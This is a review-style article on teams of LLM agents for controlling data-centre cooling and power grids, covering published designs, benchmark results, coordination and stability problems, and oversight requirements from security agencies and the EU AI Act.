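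The valves could also move before the operator has read any explanation, because none of the agents' described jobs includes waiting for the operator's approval. Naug and colleagues found that an LLM took about 1 second to write a short explanation, nearly 5 seconds for a detailed one and 15 seconds for one of roughly 1,500 words. Acting without waiting is reasonable for a small change to a valve, but it means the operator supervises the controller without approving each action.

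For these readings, the LLM's explanation included advice to cut the first group's share of coolant to 0.1 and give the rest to the third group. The design doesn't specify what should happen to such advice. The operator could enter the new openings by hand, or the control agent could receive the suggestion as an input. In the second case, a component meant to explain decisions would also influence them.

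In the RL version, the cooling-tower controller gets no readings from the cabinets. The busy cabinet affects it only when warmer water reaches the towers, and that physical connection does not appear on the bus.

### Three designs for power grids

In *Grid-Agent*, Zhang, Saber and colleagues (2025) built a team of agents that repairs faults on a simulated grid. The team looks for voltages outside their permitted range, lines carrying more than their rated capacity, and buses (the points where lines meet) cut off from the grid.

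A topology agent reads the network and lists the violations. A planner agent, which uses an LLM, receives this list, the permitted actions and an order of preference. The planner should try opening or closing switches first, then using batteries, and reduce customers' supply only as a last resort. It must return a structured list of commands. An executor agent applies these to a copy of the network and runs a power-flow solver to calculate the resulting voltages and flows. A validator agent then checks for remaining or new violations. If the plan has not helped, the software restores the earlier state and the planner tries again. Once a plan succeeds, a summariser agent explains it and stores it as an example for training the LLM.

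The solver is necessary because a change in one place affects the whole network. For every bus $i$, the power entering the network must satisfy

$$P_i = V_i\sum_j V_j\big[G_{ij}\cos(\delta_i-\delta_j)+B_{ij}\sin(\delta_i-\delta_j)\big],$$

where $V$ and $\delta$ are the size and phase angle of the voltage at each bus, and $G$ and $B$ describe the lines between them. A second equation of the same form covers reactive power, the part of the flow that supports voltage without doing useful work. Closing one switch changes $G$ and $B$, and the solver must then find a new set of voltages that satisfies all the equations together. An LLM can suggest which switch to close, but it has no reliable way to solve these equations by generating text.

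Two features of Grid-Agent limit how directly it could be used in a control room. On large networks, the planner receives details only of the equipment near the violations and a summary of the healthy areas. This keeps the input short but could leave out a useful switch further away. In simulation, the planner can also add a battery at a bus of its choice, but a real operator can usually only charge or discharge batteries that are already installed.

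*GridMind* (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025) presents a system that answers engineers' questions. One specialist agent runs optimal power flow, the dispatch calculation described earlier. Another runs contingency analysis, which tests what would happen if each line or other component failed in turn. A planner agent decides which specialist a request needs, and a coordinator manages the information the agents share.

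In one example, an engineer asks the system to solve a standard test grid with 118 buses. The power-flow agent calls a solver, checks that the solution is valid and stores the results in named fields, such as total cost and lowest voltage. The engineer then raises the load at bus 10 to 50 megawatts, and the agent records the change and solves the grid again. When the engineer asks which failures would be most serious, the contingency agent checks the record of changes to see whether it can reuse the stored solution or needs a new one. The LLM's instructions forbid it to make up results, and every number in its reply should correspond to a stored field.

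The LLM still makes judgements about those numbers. In another example, losing one line pushes two others to 118% and 121% of their ratings and lowers the voltage at one bus to 0.928 of its normal value. The LLM has to decide whether this is worse than, say, a failure that causes a single larger overload. Jin and colleagues deliberately let it weigh several kinds of evidence instead of using one formula, so an engineer can check every figure in the ranking and still disagree with the order.

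The third design comes from the French transmission operator RTE. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (Picault and Goubet, 2026) describes agents that help experts with grid studies, such as comparing ways to relieve an overloaded line. A planning agent proposes the steps, and the expert approves or changes them. Executor agents then run the simulations and return the results to the expert, who decides what to try next. The agents can alter a model of the grid, but they cannot operate the grid's equipment.

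RTE has built the first part, a server that gives agents access to 34 functions of its grid simulator. The server uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI agents to software and data. Most MCP servers treat each request separately, but each step of a grid study builds on earlier ones, so RTE's server keeps the modified network in memory throughout a session. It also filters long results before they reach the LLM, but keeps the details available on request. One function exports Python code that an auditor can run to repeat the calculations without the agents or an LLM.

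Picault and Goubet call their work a position paper and have yet to publish measured results. In early tests, their agent completed an analysis of single failures on standard test grids and on full-size RTE grids. Of the three systems, theirs keeps agents furthest from equipment, and it is the only one that a grid operator is developing for its own use.

### Who coordinates the agents

In central orchestration, one component assigns the tasks and collects the results. *OptAgent* (2026), a system for running buildings, has a concierge agent that deals with the user, a central orchestrator and 11 specialists. The orchestrator makes a rough plan from little more than the names of the agents and their tools, then gives each specialist its step. LLM-LC is also centrally coordinated, since an orchestration agent manages the messages and the bus only carries them.

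According to *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine* (2026), a review of medical agents, a central coordinator keeps the agents consistent and gives people a clear place to intervene, but it can delay every task, and its failure can stop the whole team. The same trade-off applies equally to a cooling plant. The coordinator can be a software framework instead of an LLM, as in *DCcluster-Opt*, where the framework runs the agents through a set workflow. This makes the order of work easier to predict than if a model chose it each time.

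A hierarchy has coordinators at more than one level. *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Framework for Carbon-Efficient Liquid-Cooled Data Center Clusters* (Sarkar, Naug and colleagues, 2025) uses a top-level agent to distribute work among data centres and lower-level agents to manage each site. Zhang and colleagues suggest a similar hierarchy for large grids, in which regional agents handle local violations and report major changes to a central agent. This arrangement suits infrastructure because it resembles the existing control layers and lets a slow coordinator set goals for faster controllers below it.

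The coordinator's view of the plant depends on the agents beneath it. *Smart Adaptive Computing Across the Continuum* (2026), which covers computing systems from small devices to the cloud, distinguishes coordinators that receive raw data from those that receive reports that other agents have filtered. Filtering makes a large system manageable, but if a regional agent leaves out an early warning, the coordinator can't act on it.

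In peer-to-peer coordination, agents negotiate directly and none is in charge. The team can keep working after one agent fails, but the medical review warns that looser coordination may be less reliable where safety is critical. If two cabinets share a pump and both need more coolant, a central agent can divide the flow between them. Peers need a shared rule, or each may keep opening its valves while the pressure drops for both. None of the cooling and grid designs above relies on peer-to-peer coordination alone.

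### Is a team better than one agent?

Naug and colleagues present their agents as an alternative to "monolithic" controllers, in which a single system does everything. They argue that a single agent "fails to generalize" to new conditions and that operators will never deploy a controller they can't understand or trust.

Their evidence for the claim about generalisation comes from RL. They say joint training failed because the towers and blade groups are only weakly linked thermally and because the problem is so large, since Frontier has about 10,000 blade groups. That supports dividing control by machine, though their best design uses one shared network for all the cabinets and runs it separately on each cabinet's readings. They trained it on five cabinets and used it on simulated plants with up to 25. The result doesn't show that separate LLM agents for control, maintenance and explanation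 work better than one LLM with the same tools.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that a single system would struggle with the whole repair task, but their experiments change only the LLM inside the planner, so they don't test this claim either. Picault and Goubet give a more practical reason for specialisation: an agent with few tools and a narrow task needs less information in its input. This is a benefit, although it should matter less as LLMs get better at handling long inputs.

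The argument about understanding and trust is stronger, but each of the advantages that a team could bring depends on an assumption.

People can inspect the work at each hand-off, which is the most obvious advantage of using a team of agents. In *DCcluster-Opt*, an engineer can compare the sensor agent's record with the analyst's strategy and the planner's decisions to see where a mistake entered. This assumes that the agents' messages contain the information that determined the action. An engineer learns little from a strategy such as "reduce carbon emissions" if the planner would have made the same decisions without it.

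Separate parts are also easier to replace. Zhang and colleagues tried six LLMs as the planner without redesigning the other agents. Four solved every test scenario, but the smallest solved only 44%. A new model can fit the interface and still make the team much worse, so the owner has to retest the whole team after replacing one part.

Using several agents also allows each to have its own permissions. In LLM-LC, only the sensor agent needs access to the valves, and Picault and Goubet want people who operate the grid to have different tools from those who plan its expansion. Ordinary software has to enforce these permissions, because an instruction in a prompt can't reliably restrict an agent. The permissions also have to cover indirect control. LLM-LC's configuration agent never moves a valve, but it can change the control parameters and the settings of the LLM agents, so it may need tighter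 restrictions than the control agent.

Trusted solvers can do the numerical work. In *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026) set a rule that the system reports a number only if a trusted tool produced it and it passed a separate check. They argue that an LLM writes right and wrong numbers with equal confidence, so an operator can't tell them apart by reading. The rule depends on the agent giving the solver the right problem and on the solver's model matching the real grid. It also doesn't ensure a good plan. One of their agents follows the rule but repaired only 17 of 39 simulated grid failures.

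GridMind is designed to leave calculations to trusted software. Grid-Agent does this in part, since its planner proposes actions and a solver calculates their effects. In LLM-LC, the cooling design, when an LLM serves as the control agent, it generates the setpoint and valve openings itself. The toolbox can only check these numbers, so the design doesn't get the full benefit of trusted software.

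Finally, *DCcluster-Opt* says that operators can change the controller's objectives and constraints by editing a plain-language prompt, without retraining. Its main comparisons, however, test larger groups of data centres, not changed goals. This approach assumes that the LLM will interpret the words as the operator intended and that the agents choosing the actions will follow them. It is doubtful that a control agent trained to copy an RL policy would do so, because its training examples all reflect the old reward. If an operator asks for cooler servers tonight, the agent may keep choosing the same setpoints. Changing limits in a settings file would be less convenient, but the operator could be more certain that the change had taken effect.

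## What tests and deployments show

Most published figures for Naug and colleagues' cooling design concern its RL policies. They help show how best to divide a plant among learned controllers, but they come from simulation and do not measure how the full team of LLM agents performs.

### RL policies in the cooling plant

Naug and colleagues started with rule-based control throughout a simulated plant and replaced it piece by piece with reinforcement learning (RL). The plant had two cooling towers and five cabinets, each with three blade groups. They tested every design on a trace of heat load and weather not used in training, and measured the share of time that blade groups stayed between 20 and 40 °C and how much power the towers drew. They did this once with proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and once with soft actor-critic (SAC), which also rewards a policy for varying its actions during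 training.

| Design | PPO: time in range | PPO: tower power | SAC: time in range | SAC: tower power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules everywhere | 76.92% | 237.31 kW | 76.92% | 237.31 kW |
| RL towers, rule-based cabinets | 79.21% | 246.46 kW | 44.61% | 208.37 kW |
| Rule-based towers, RL cabinets without valve control | 64.91% | 217.60 kW | 55.05% | 235.16 kW |
| Rule-based towers, RL cabinets with valve control | 77.13% | 217.37 kW | 57.11% | 242.86 kW |
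| Independent RL agents for towers and cabinets | 78.24% | 218.11 kW | 79.31% | 213.84 kW |
| Shared policy with centralised action | 90.46% | 207.37 kW | 80.18% | 216.16 kW |
| Shared policy with centralised action and several heads | 95.63% | 206.52 kW | 84.33% | 225.32 kW |

In centralised action, one network chooses the actions for all the cabinets in a batch, using each cabinet's own readings. The multi-head version splits the network's output so that one part sets the coolant temperature and flow, while another divides the coolant among the blade groups.

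All three designs with RL in both the towers and the cabinets beat the rules on temperature and power, whichever algorithm trained them, which is the firmest result in the table. With PPO, adding an RL agent for the towers to a plant that already had RL in its cabinets raised time in range by about one percentage point. Sharing a policy among the cabinets added another 12 points, probably because every cabinet's experience then trained the same network. The multi-head output added five more and made the valves follow the heat more closely, raising the rank correlation between a blade group's heat load and its valve opening from 0.215 to 0.680. Pooling experience and structuring the output therefore improved control much more than adding a controller did.

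With SAC training, time in range still improves down the last three rows, but only to 84.33%, and tower power rises by 5%. While the multi-head policy is best on both measures under PPO, an owner using SAC would have to decide how much extra power the steadier temperatures were worth.

At 95.63%, the average blade group is still outside its range for about an hour a day, and the average doesn't show which servers ran hot or by how much. Naug and colleagues found that the multi-head policy sometimes gave the first blade group too little coolant because its heat load was low. The results also come from a single test trace and have no error bars, so a gap of one point may be noise.

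The multi-head policy still worked fairly well on larger simulated plants. With 10 to 25 cabinets, it kept blade groups in range 86% to 96% of the time, compared with 68% to 83% for the rules. Its effect on power use was less consistent. With 25 cabinets, the towers used 20% less power than under the rules, but with 15 they used 2% more.

Naug and colleagues also tested the LLMs they had trained to copy the RL policies. A fine-tuned Qwen model produced the lowest average blade temperature and tower power, beating the rules, LLMs that had seen only a few examples and, unexpectedly, the RL policy it was copying. Its training data favoured states in which the policy strongly preferred one action, so it may have dropped some of the policy's erratic choices. The result could also be luck, and only repeated runs could distinguish between the two explanations.

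The closest thing to a test of the agent team is the follow-up with eight agents on the simulated Frontier plant. Naug and colleagues report that a controller combining RL with an LLM kept blades at an average of 28.29 °C, with carbon emissions of 11.1 kg per hour. Both figures were the lowest among the controllers they compared, which included conventional baselines and other LLM configurations. But they compared control strategies, so the results can't show whether eight agents did better than one agent would have with the same policy, LLM and tools.

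### Power grid tests

Grid-Agent, the team of AI agents that repairs faults on a simulated grid, has the highest reported success rate of the grid systems. Zhang and colleagues tested it on seven scenarios on standard networks of 14, 30 and 69 buses, the hardest with 29 simultaneous violations. It resolved every scenario with most of the planner LLMs tested, but its success rate fell to 63% and 44% with the two smallest. The fastest planner took less than 6 seconds on average, and the larger ones took more than 16.

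Those scores compare LLMs within one team. Zhang and colleagues describe the team as more efficient than traditional approaches because the best planners fixed nearly three violations per action, but they leave a comparison with optimal power flow to future work. A conventional solver might have repaired the same grids with fewer actions or less lost supply. The efficiency measure can also make weak planners look better than they are because it counts only successful runs, and the LLM with the 44% success rate scored very well on it.

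Rojas and colleagues compared each of their tool-using agents with the same baseline, an LLM working alone on the same data. The agent that repaired 17 of 39 grid failures cut total violations by 52.3%. Another agent, which schedules electric-car charging, matched the best schedule found by a conventional solver, while the LLM alone left 7.5 to 9.5 times as much demand unmet. The match is expected because the agent gets its schedule from a solver. The LLM adds the ability to set up the problem from a plain-language request, which is useful but does not improve control.

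*PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) is a stricter test. It used a 39-bus grid with 46 lines and transformers, which gives 1,035 possible pairs of simultaneous failures. An agent could check 80 pairs in a simulator and then had to submit the 20 it ranked as worst. A simple script that checked the pairs already carrying the most load found 51.9% of the true worst 20. GPT-5.5 found 30.0% on average, with wide variation between operating conditions. The best of three smaller LLMs found 8.1% on average, about as many as random choice would find.

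The agents could have matched the script, because they had its tool for ranking pairs by load. GPT-5.5 used its full budget of checks and submitted its answers properly, so it fell short because of the pairs it chose to check. Command-R, one of the smaller LLMs, checked 13% of the worst pairs but usually stopped without submitting a list. None of the LLM agents tried to relieve the overloads, although they had a tool for that. A script that used this tool reduced the severity of the worst cases by 7.7%. The grid model ignores voltage, so the test measures search and workflow more than full security analysis.

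Single agents did much better in *PowerAgentBench-Dyn* (Zhang, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026), a companion benchmark on how grids behave in the seconds after a fault. The agents received a faulty computer model of a solar plant and had five attempts to make it pass eight tests by changing four controller gains. Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in all ten of their runs, usually at the first attempt, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 succeeded in nine.

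In the benchmark's other task, an agent had to pick the worst three of ten short circuits, simulate them and compare remedies. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed it every time, two Claude models completed it nine times out of ten, and a small Qwen model never did. Typical runs took about 6 to 12 minutes. Most of Haiku's and Qwen's failures came from operating the simulator rather than judging the faults. But with only ten candidates, an engineer could simulate them all, which is how the researchers established the right answer.

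Developers have released stronger LLMs since these tests, so current agents would probably score higher. But even with newer LLMs, none of the experiments would compare a team of agents with a single agent that has the same LLM, tools and budget.

### Teams against single agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared single agents with teams on other kinds of work. It tested 260 combinations of agents and tasks with matched computing budgets, so a team could not do better just by using more compute. Whether a team helped depended on the task and on how the agents coordinated. Splitting a fixed budget left each agent with less compute for complicated tool use. Where a single agent already did well, coordination did more harm than good.

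The way a team of agents was organised had a large effect on errors. Agents that worked independently amplified errors 17.2 times, because nothing checked their mistakes before they reached the final output. A central coordinator that checked the other agents' work limited this to 4.4 times. These figures come from other tasks and should not be applied to valve control, but the same mechanism applies. In Grid-Agent, a validator provides such a check by running a power-flow calculation before accepting a plan. In LLM-LC, the cooling design, the orchestration agent manages messages and errors, but its published role does not include checking whether a setpoint is sensible.

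*Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that performance in well-run teams rose with the number of agents, peaked at a size that depended on the task, and then fell as redundant information and conflicting arguments accumulated. The amount of text a team processed grew with the square of its size, so doubling the number of agents roughly quadrupled the text.

A second agent is of little use as a check if it only repeats the first. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gives a method for estimating, from a small pilot, how many agents in a team contribute independent evidence. The method measures how much the agents' answers differ and how strongly their mistakes coincide. For some teams the estimate has a fixed upper limit, beyond which extra agents add nothing. An owner who wants one agent to check another could run such a pilot before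 relying on the check.

Most of this research leaves out the user. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) looks at settings where both the user and the agents can act, and concludes that the burden of proof lies with the multi-agent design. That seems right for infrastructure, where control-room operators also change setpoints, at least until someone runs a matched test on a plant.

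### How sound controllers can fail together

Agents that control infrastructure can have a problem that question-answering teams don't, because they act on the same physical system. In one example from the table of cooling results, Naug and colleagues combined a PPO-trained tower policy with rule-based cabinet controls. Tower power rose to 246.46 kW, about 4% above the 237.31 kW with rule-based control throughout. They attribute the increase to aggressive valve movements by the rule-based controls.

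That can be only part of the explanation. The SAC-trained tower policy ran alongside the same rules and cut tower power, but the blades got much hotter, so the outcome depended on which controllers were paired. The PPO policy's own average reward also fell, so it was not improving its own results by making the cabinets' results worse. An owner who replaces one controller in a working plant therefore has to test the new one with the controllers that stay.

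A simple calculation shows how agents can interfere even when each is well behaved. Suppose the servers are 1 °C too warm, and an agent applies a correction of $k$ times the error in every cycle, leaving a fraction $1-k$ of the error. With $k = 1.2$, the agent overshoots, so the servers are 0.2 °C too cool after one cycle and 0.04 °C too warm after two, and the error soon vanishes.

Now add another agent with the same setting that reads the same thermometer at the same moment. For $n$ such agents the error follows

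$$e_{t+1} = (1-nk)\,e_t,$$

so two agents with $k = 1.2$ multiply it by −1.4 in each cycle. The servers go from 1 °C too warm to 1.4 °C too cool, then 1.96 °C too warm, then 2.74 °C too cool. In a real plant the swings would grow until a valve or pump reached its limit. The error shrinks only if $nk$ lies between 0 and 2, and neither agent can check that condition without knowing about the other.

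Agents that make small corrections can help each other. With a gain of $k = 0.4$, one agent leaves 60% of the error and two acting at once leave 20%. Problems arise when the total correction is too large. Engineers can limit it by giving one agent sole control of a temperature or by halving each agent's gain. They can also make the agents take turns, each using fresh readings, so that two agents with $k = 1.2$ leave only 4% of the error after both have acted. Noticing the overlap is harder, because one agent may lower the coolant setpoint while another speeds up the pump, and both actions cool the same servers.

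### A budget for change

*A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, March 2026) addresses a related but more general problem. It defines five levels of agency by what a controller may change while it runs. At level 1, the controller follows a fixed rule. At level 2 it can adjust its own parameters, at level 3 it can choose between ready-made strategies or tools, at level 4 it can rearrange how its components connect, and at level 5 it can change its goals. Each level includes the powers of the lower ones.

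Every such power uses up some of the plant's stability. For an agent that adjusts parameters and switches between controllers, Eslami and Yu calculate the remaining margin as

$$\lambda = \gamma - L_\theta\rho - \beta\bar\tau - \frac{\ln\nu}{\tau_a}.$$

$\gamma$ is the rate at which disturbances die away when nobody changes the controller. The agent adjusts parameters at a rate of up to $\rho$, takes up to $\bar\tau$ seconds to decide, and waits $\tau_a$ seconds on average between switches. The constants $L_\theta$, $\beta$ and $\nu$ describe how sensitive the plant is to these adjustments, delays and switches. If $\lambda$ is positive, disturbances are certain to die away. The full version subtracts further terms for changing goals and rearranging components.

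The switching term is the least intuitive, because both controllers may be stable on their own. A switch can leave the plant in a worse state for the new controller, which then needs time to recover. In Eslami and Yu's simulated example, recovery takes about 1.3 seconds with no delay or parameter adjustment. If the agent switches much more often than that, the disturbance grows.

In one simulation with slow adjustment, a delay of 0.03 seconds and a switch every 4 seconds, the margin was 0.609 − 0.120 − 0.075 − 0.197 = 0.217, and the plant settled. With much faster adjustment, a delay of 0.2 seconds and a switch every 0.4 seconds, the margin was −4.662 and the plant diverged. A delay of about a quarter of a second would use up the whole margin in this example, and most LLMs take longer than that to answer. A cooling loop tolerates longer delays because it responds more slowly.

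Under the formula, a team of agents can lose the guarantee even if each agent alone would stay well within the limit. With the constants from the simulation, the limit is 0.609. If one agent's parameter changes use up 0.30, another's switching takes 0.30 and a third's delay takes 0.10, the total is 0.70 and the guarantee no longer holds. Eslami and Yu point out that no single agent can generally verify the condition when different agents control its terms. The team needs either a shared budget or a supervisor that limits the total.

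The theory still lags behind the designs, since it covers only a single agent, not teams. Its condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a plant with a negative margin may still be stable. Nobody has a reliable way to estimate the constants for an LLM, either. The practical advice is easier to use. Eslami and Yu recommend limiting how fast an agent may change parameters, making it wait between switches, and adding hysteresis, which means requiring a clear change in conditions before the controller switches back. The trim-and-respond rule has a crude form of hysteresis, since a single cooling request changes nothing.

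### Errors at the hand-offs

Mistakes can also build up as information passes along a team. Suppose a decision goes through five hand-offs and each is right 99% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is

$$0.99^5 \approx 0.951.$$

A controller that acts every five minutes completes 288 cycles a day, so about 14 of them would contain a fault. Reducing that to one faulty cycle a day would require each hand-off to be right about 99.93% of the time.

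A single agent working through the same five steps with the same reliability would make just as many mistakes, so this arithmetic alone is not an argument against teams. A team does worse only if the hand-offs add errors, for example when an analyst agent's summary omits an important reading. Having one agent catch mistakes improves the team's results. A checker that stopped nine faults in ten would cut the 14 faulty cycles to between one and two.

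The weak assumption is that errors in the five steps are independent. If one confusing reading caused errors in all five steps at once, only about three cycles a day would be faulty, but a checker built on the same LLM might accept those mistakes. A power-flow solver or a fixed temperature limit is a better check here because it doesn't share the LLM's weaknesses.

The effect of a faulty control cycle depends on the system being controlled. Water warms slowly, and a poor coolant setpoint usually lasts only until the next reading. But a wrong switching command on a grid can overload a line and trip its protection long before the next cycle begins.

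### What is in service in late 2026

Owners can give an AI one of three degrees of authority. It can offer advice that a person carries out, prepare commands that a person must approve, or act by itself within limits while people supervise. Almost all published uses of LLM agents in infrastructure are still advisory or simulated.

AI controllers have their longest record of autonomous action in cooling. DeepMind's controllers have directed cooling at Google data centres and in three-month trials at two other sites, and other companies describe similar systems. The companies themselves reported most of the savings figures, and the three-month trials are the best documented. But these systems are learned optimisers, so their record does not show that a team of LLM agents can do the same job safely. The trial that NTT Data and Daikin planned for July 2026 is not yet evidence either way.

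Examples of approved action are the hardest to find. Experts at the French operator RTE approve the steps of a grid study, but those steps, like Grid-Agent's commands, run only on a model of the grid. The benchmark by Mylonas and colleagues lets a person approve selected actions, but they did not use that option in their published results. None of these projects has yet reported LLM agents preparing commands for live equipment.

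The US Department of Energy uses AI in an advisory role. According to Federal News Network's *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (2026), officials said in November that AI was helping them find weaknesses in the grid and model how critical systems depend on one another. The department also funds C2E2, a tool that uses LLMs to help grid security staff see when and where an attack is happening. The department says C2E2 cuts the time needed to process system data from two months to a few hours and locates threats with 95% accuracy. These are the funder's own figures, and the accuracy is hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate because real attacks are rare. The next phase of research will look at how to prevent the LLM from inventing or missing attacks.

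The Department of Energy is also funding testing. In April, its *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026) announced Mjölnir, a testbed at the laboratory that evaluates AI models that support energy operations, planning and grid management. Mjölnir is part of a wider research programme, the Genesis Mission. CDO Magazine's *DOE Launches ‘Mjölnir’ AI Testbed to Secure Energy Infrastructure* (2026) reports $293 million in funding for 26 challenges under that programme, only some of which concern the security of AI tools.

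In July the Department of Energy released Stormbreaker, a testbed for LLMs and AI agents in power systems and operational technology. Its announcement, *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026), describes two ways of using it. Configuration transfer changes one or more parts of a system, such as the prompt, the tools or the environment, and measures the effect. Limit discovery makes a scenario steadily harder until the model fails. With configuration transfer, a utility could change only the number of agents while keeping the LLM, the tools and the plant the same, a comparison that the cooling and grid studies lack. The announcement includes no results.

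## Why regulators and security agencies ask for audit trails and capable operators

Testbeds such as Stormbreaker can measure how well an agentic controller performs. Regulators and security agencies also want records of what it did and staff who can run the infrastructure without it. Meeting these demands costs money and can slow the controller down, so the reasons for them need as much scrutiny as the controllers.

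### What the reasons support

Someone has to answer for an outage, and a utility can't pass that duty to its software. A regulator can penalise the owner for an outage without any logs, but records become essential when several parties share the blame. Suppose servers overheat after an agent raises the coolant setpoint. The vendor may be at fault if the model failed to account for a correct temperature reading, the owner if the sensor had been broken for a month, and the operator if they approved the change despite a warning. Separating these cases requires a record of the readings, the command and the approval, but not an explanation of how the model's weights produced the command. Accountability also requires a way to override the controller, because it is unfair to blame operators for something they couldn't stop.

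Engineers also have to find faults before they restore service. The blackout of August 2003, which cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, shows the problem, though it involved no AI. An Ohio utility's alarm software had failed, and the utility's operators didn't notice for more than an hour. Investigators had to piece together the sequence of events from thousands of records, and they recommended that utilities install recorders with synchronised clocks.

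A crew that finds a breaker open needs to know whether the line is damaged or a controller opened the breaker by mistake, because restoring power to a damaged line can start a fire or kill someone. If the log shows that an agent sent the command and the relay detected no fault, the crew can inspect the line, switch the agent off and close the breaker. Restoring service therefore requires the log and a way to run without the agent. An explanation of why the agent acted is desirable at that stage, but it isn't needed until the owner decides whether to turn the agent back on.

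A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. Operating experience alone is weak evidence when failures are rare. If a controller fails dangerously at a rate of $p$ per hour, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ hours is $e^{-pn}$. This falls to 5% when

$$n \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

Showing with 95% confidence that dangerous failures happen less than once in 100,000 hours would take about 300,000 hours of operation without one, or 34 years at a single plant. Strictly, the count would have to start again with a new version of the model.

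Engineers can avoid much of this difficulty by putting the protection outside the AI. If an independent thermostat shuts servers down before they overheat, the safety case can rest mainly on the thermostat, even if the AI is quite opaque. Evidence about the AI's decisions becomes a core requirement only when the safety argument depends on those decisions.

Rare emergencies are the main reason for wanting capable operators. An ice storm can bring down a combination of lines that no training data included, and the controller may perform worst in just such an emergency. But people have little practice with these events either, and most grid operators have never restarted a grid after a total blackout. An owner needs a tested way to run without the AI, which doesn't always require much skill. In a cooling plant, it may be a cautious fixed setpoint. Restarting a grid does require skilled operators,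 because they have to bring up generators that need no outside power and reconnect customers in small blocks while keeping the frequency steady. The ability to reconfigure the AI during the emergency is useful but less important, since the operators can switch it off.

### What nine security agencies advise

In December 2025, CISA and eight partner agencies from the United States and six other countries published voluntary guidance on AI in operational technology (OT). The agencies list a lack of explainability as a risk because it makes errors harder to diagnose and systems harder to audit, which can lengthen recovery. They also warn that operators who rely too much on AI may lose manual skills and miss dangers that the AI misses. False alarms from an AI also distract operators.

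The agencies' firmest warning is that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology (OT), because they can invent plausible but false information. Safety here means only protection from physical harm. Deciding whether a damaged line can carry power again is clearly a safety decision, but choosing a coolant setpoint to save electricity isn't necessarily one, provided that separate equipment protects the plant and its staff. Grid-Agent's planner would be close to the boundary between safety decisions and other decisions if someone connected it to a real grid.

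The agencies also advise owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, but do not call for a ban. When an AI only gives recommendations, they suggest putting these through the plant's normal procedure for approving changes. When it changes control logic itself, they suggest using safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes in the plant's state as triggers for bringing in a person. For example, an agent might adjust a setpoint by tenths of a degree on its own, but have to wait for an operator once a cabinet reached its warning temperature.

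CISA and its partners encourage owners to try explanation tools but call it an open question whether the tools are adequate for OT, so buying one isn't enough to satisfy the agencies' concern about explainability. They are more definite about records, advising owners to log the AI's inputs and outputs with timestamps, under an identity that distinguishes the AI from people and other machines.

Several recommendations concern operating without the AI. Owners should set performance and safety thresholds below which the plant returns to ordinary automation or manual control, and add the AI's possible failures to their emergency procedures. Staff should learn to check its output against other sensors or their own senses. Contracts should state when operators can disable AI features, and owners should ask whether the product works without a constant connection to the vendor's cloud. Dependence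 on that connection matters for LLM agents because a storm that brings down power lines may also cut off access to the model.

The agencies prefer designs that send data out of the OT network without giving the AI lasting access back in. This suits an AI that predicts maintenance needs, but it is hard to reconcile with agentic control because a controller has to send commands to equipment. An owner could run the agents inside the OT network, or let them submit proposals from outside through a narrow, checked channel. Either is more complicated than a one-way flow of data, and the agencies list added complexity as a risk. They also tell owners to consider established technology before choosing AI, which for a cooling plant would include model predictive control.

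### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act is binding law, but its main duties for infrastructure don't apply yet. They cover "high-risk" systems and were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the category that includes infrastructure, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

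An infrastructure AI is high-risk if its provider intends it as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amended definition of a safety component as one whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. An AI used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, efficiency or convenience doesn't qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

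The European Commission has drafted guidelines on how to apply these categories, with examples that it may update. According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a controller is high-risk under the draft only if a government has also designated the organisation using it as a critical entity under a separate EU directive. The same controller could therefore be high-risk at a large utility but not at a small one. The table gives some of the draft's examples.

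| AI system | High-risk in the draft? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Fire-alarm control in a cloud computing centre | Yes | It directly prevents damage and injury |
| Detection of anomalies in grid data, to monitor stability or shutdown | Yes | It monitors critical functions |
| Forecasting of demand to optimise a grid | No | Other systems handle core safety functions |
| Prediction of maintenance needs on a gas pipeline | No | Existing safety systems work independently |
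| Prediction of load on a digital network | No | It improves service and operations |

By this logic, a controller that only reduces a data centre's cooling bill would probably fall outside the high-risk category if separate equipment handled overheating. An agent that operates grid switches would be harder to exclude, even if its provider described it as an optimiser, because a wrong command could cut power to a hospital. An agent that supervises another system's safety function would also count as high-risk under the draft. The draft predates the final wording of the amendments, so the boundary may change.

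An owner who surrounds an opaque optimiser with independent protection makes the plant safer and, under the Act's classification, probably has fewer legal duties. But in that case the Act's high-risk rules don't require the owner to keep any record of the optimiser's choices, even though a poor setpoint can be expensive without being dangerous.

For high-risk systems, the EU AI Act covers much of the demand for audit trails and capable operators. Article 12 requires systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The provider and the deployer (the organisation using the system) must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, override its output and stop it in a safe state. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with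 the necessary competence, training and authority. The 2026 amendments postponed these duties but did not rewrite them.

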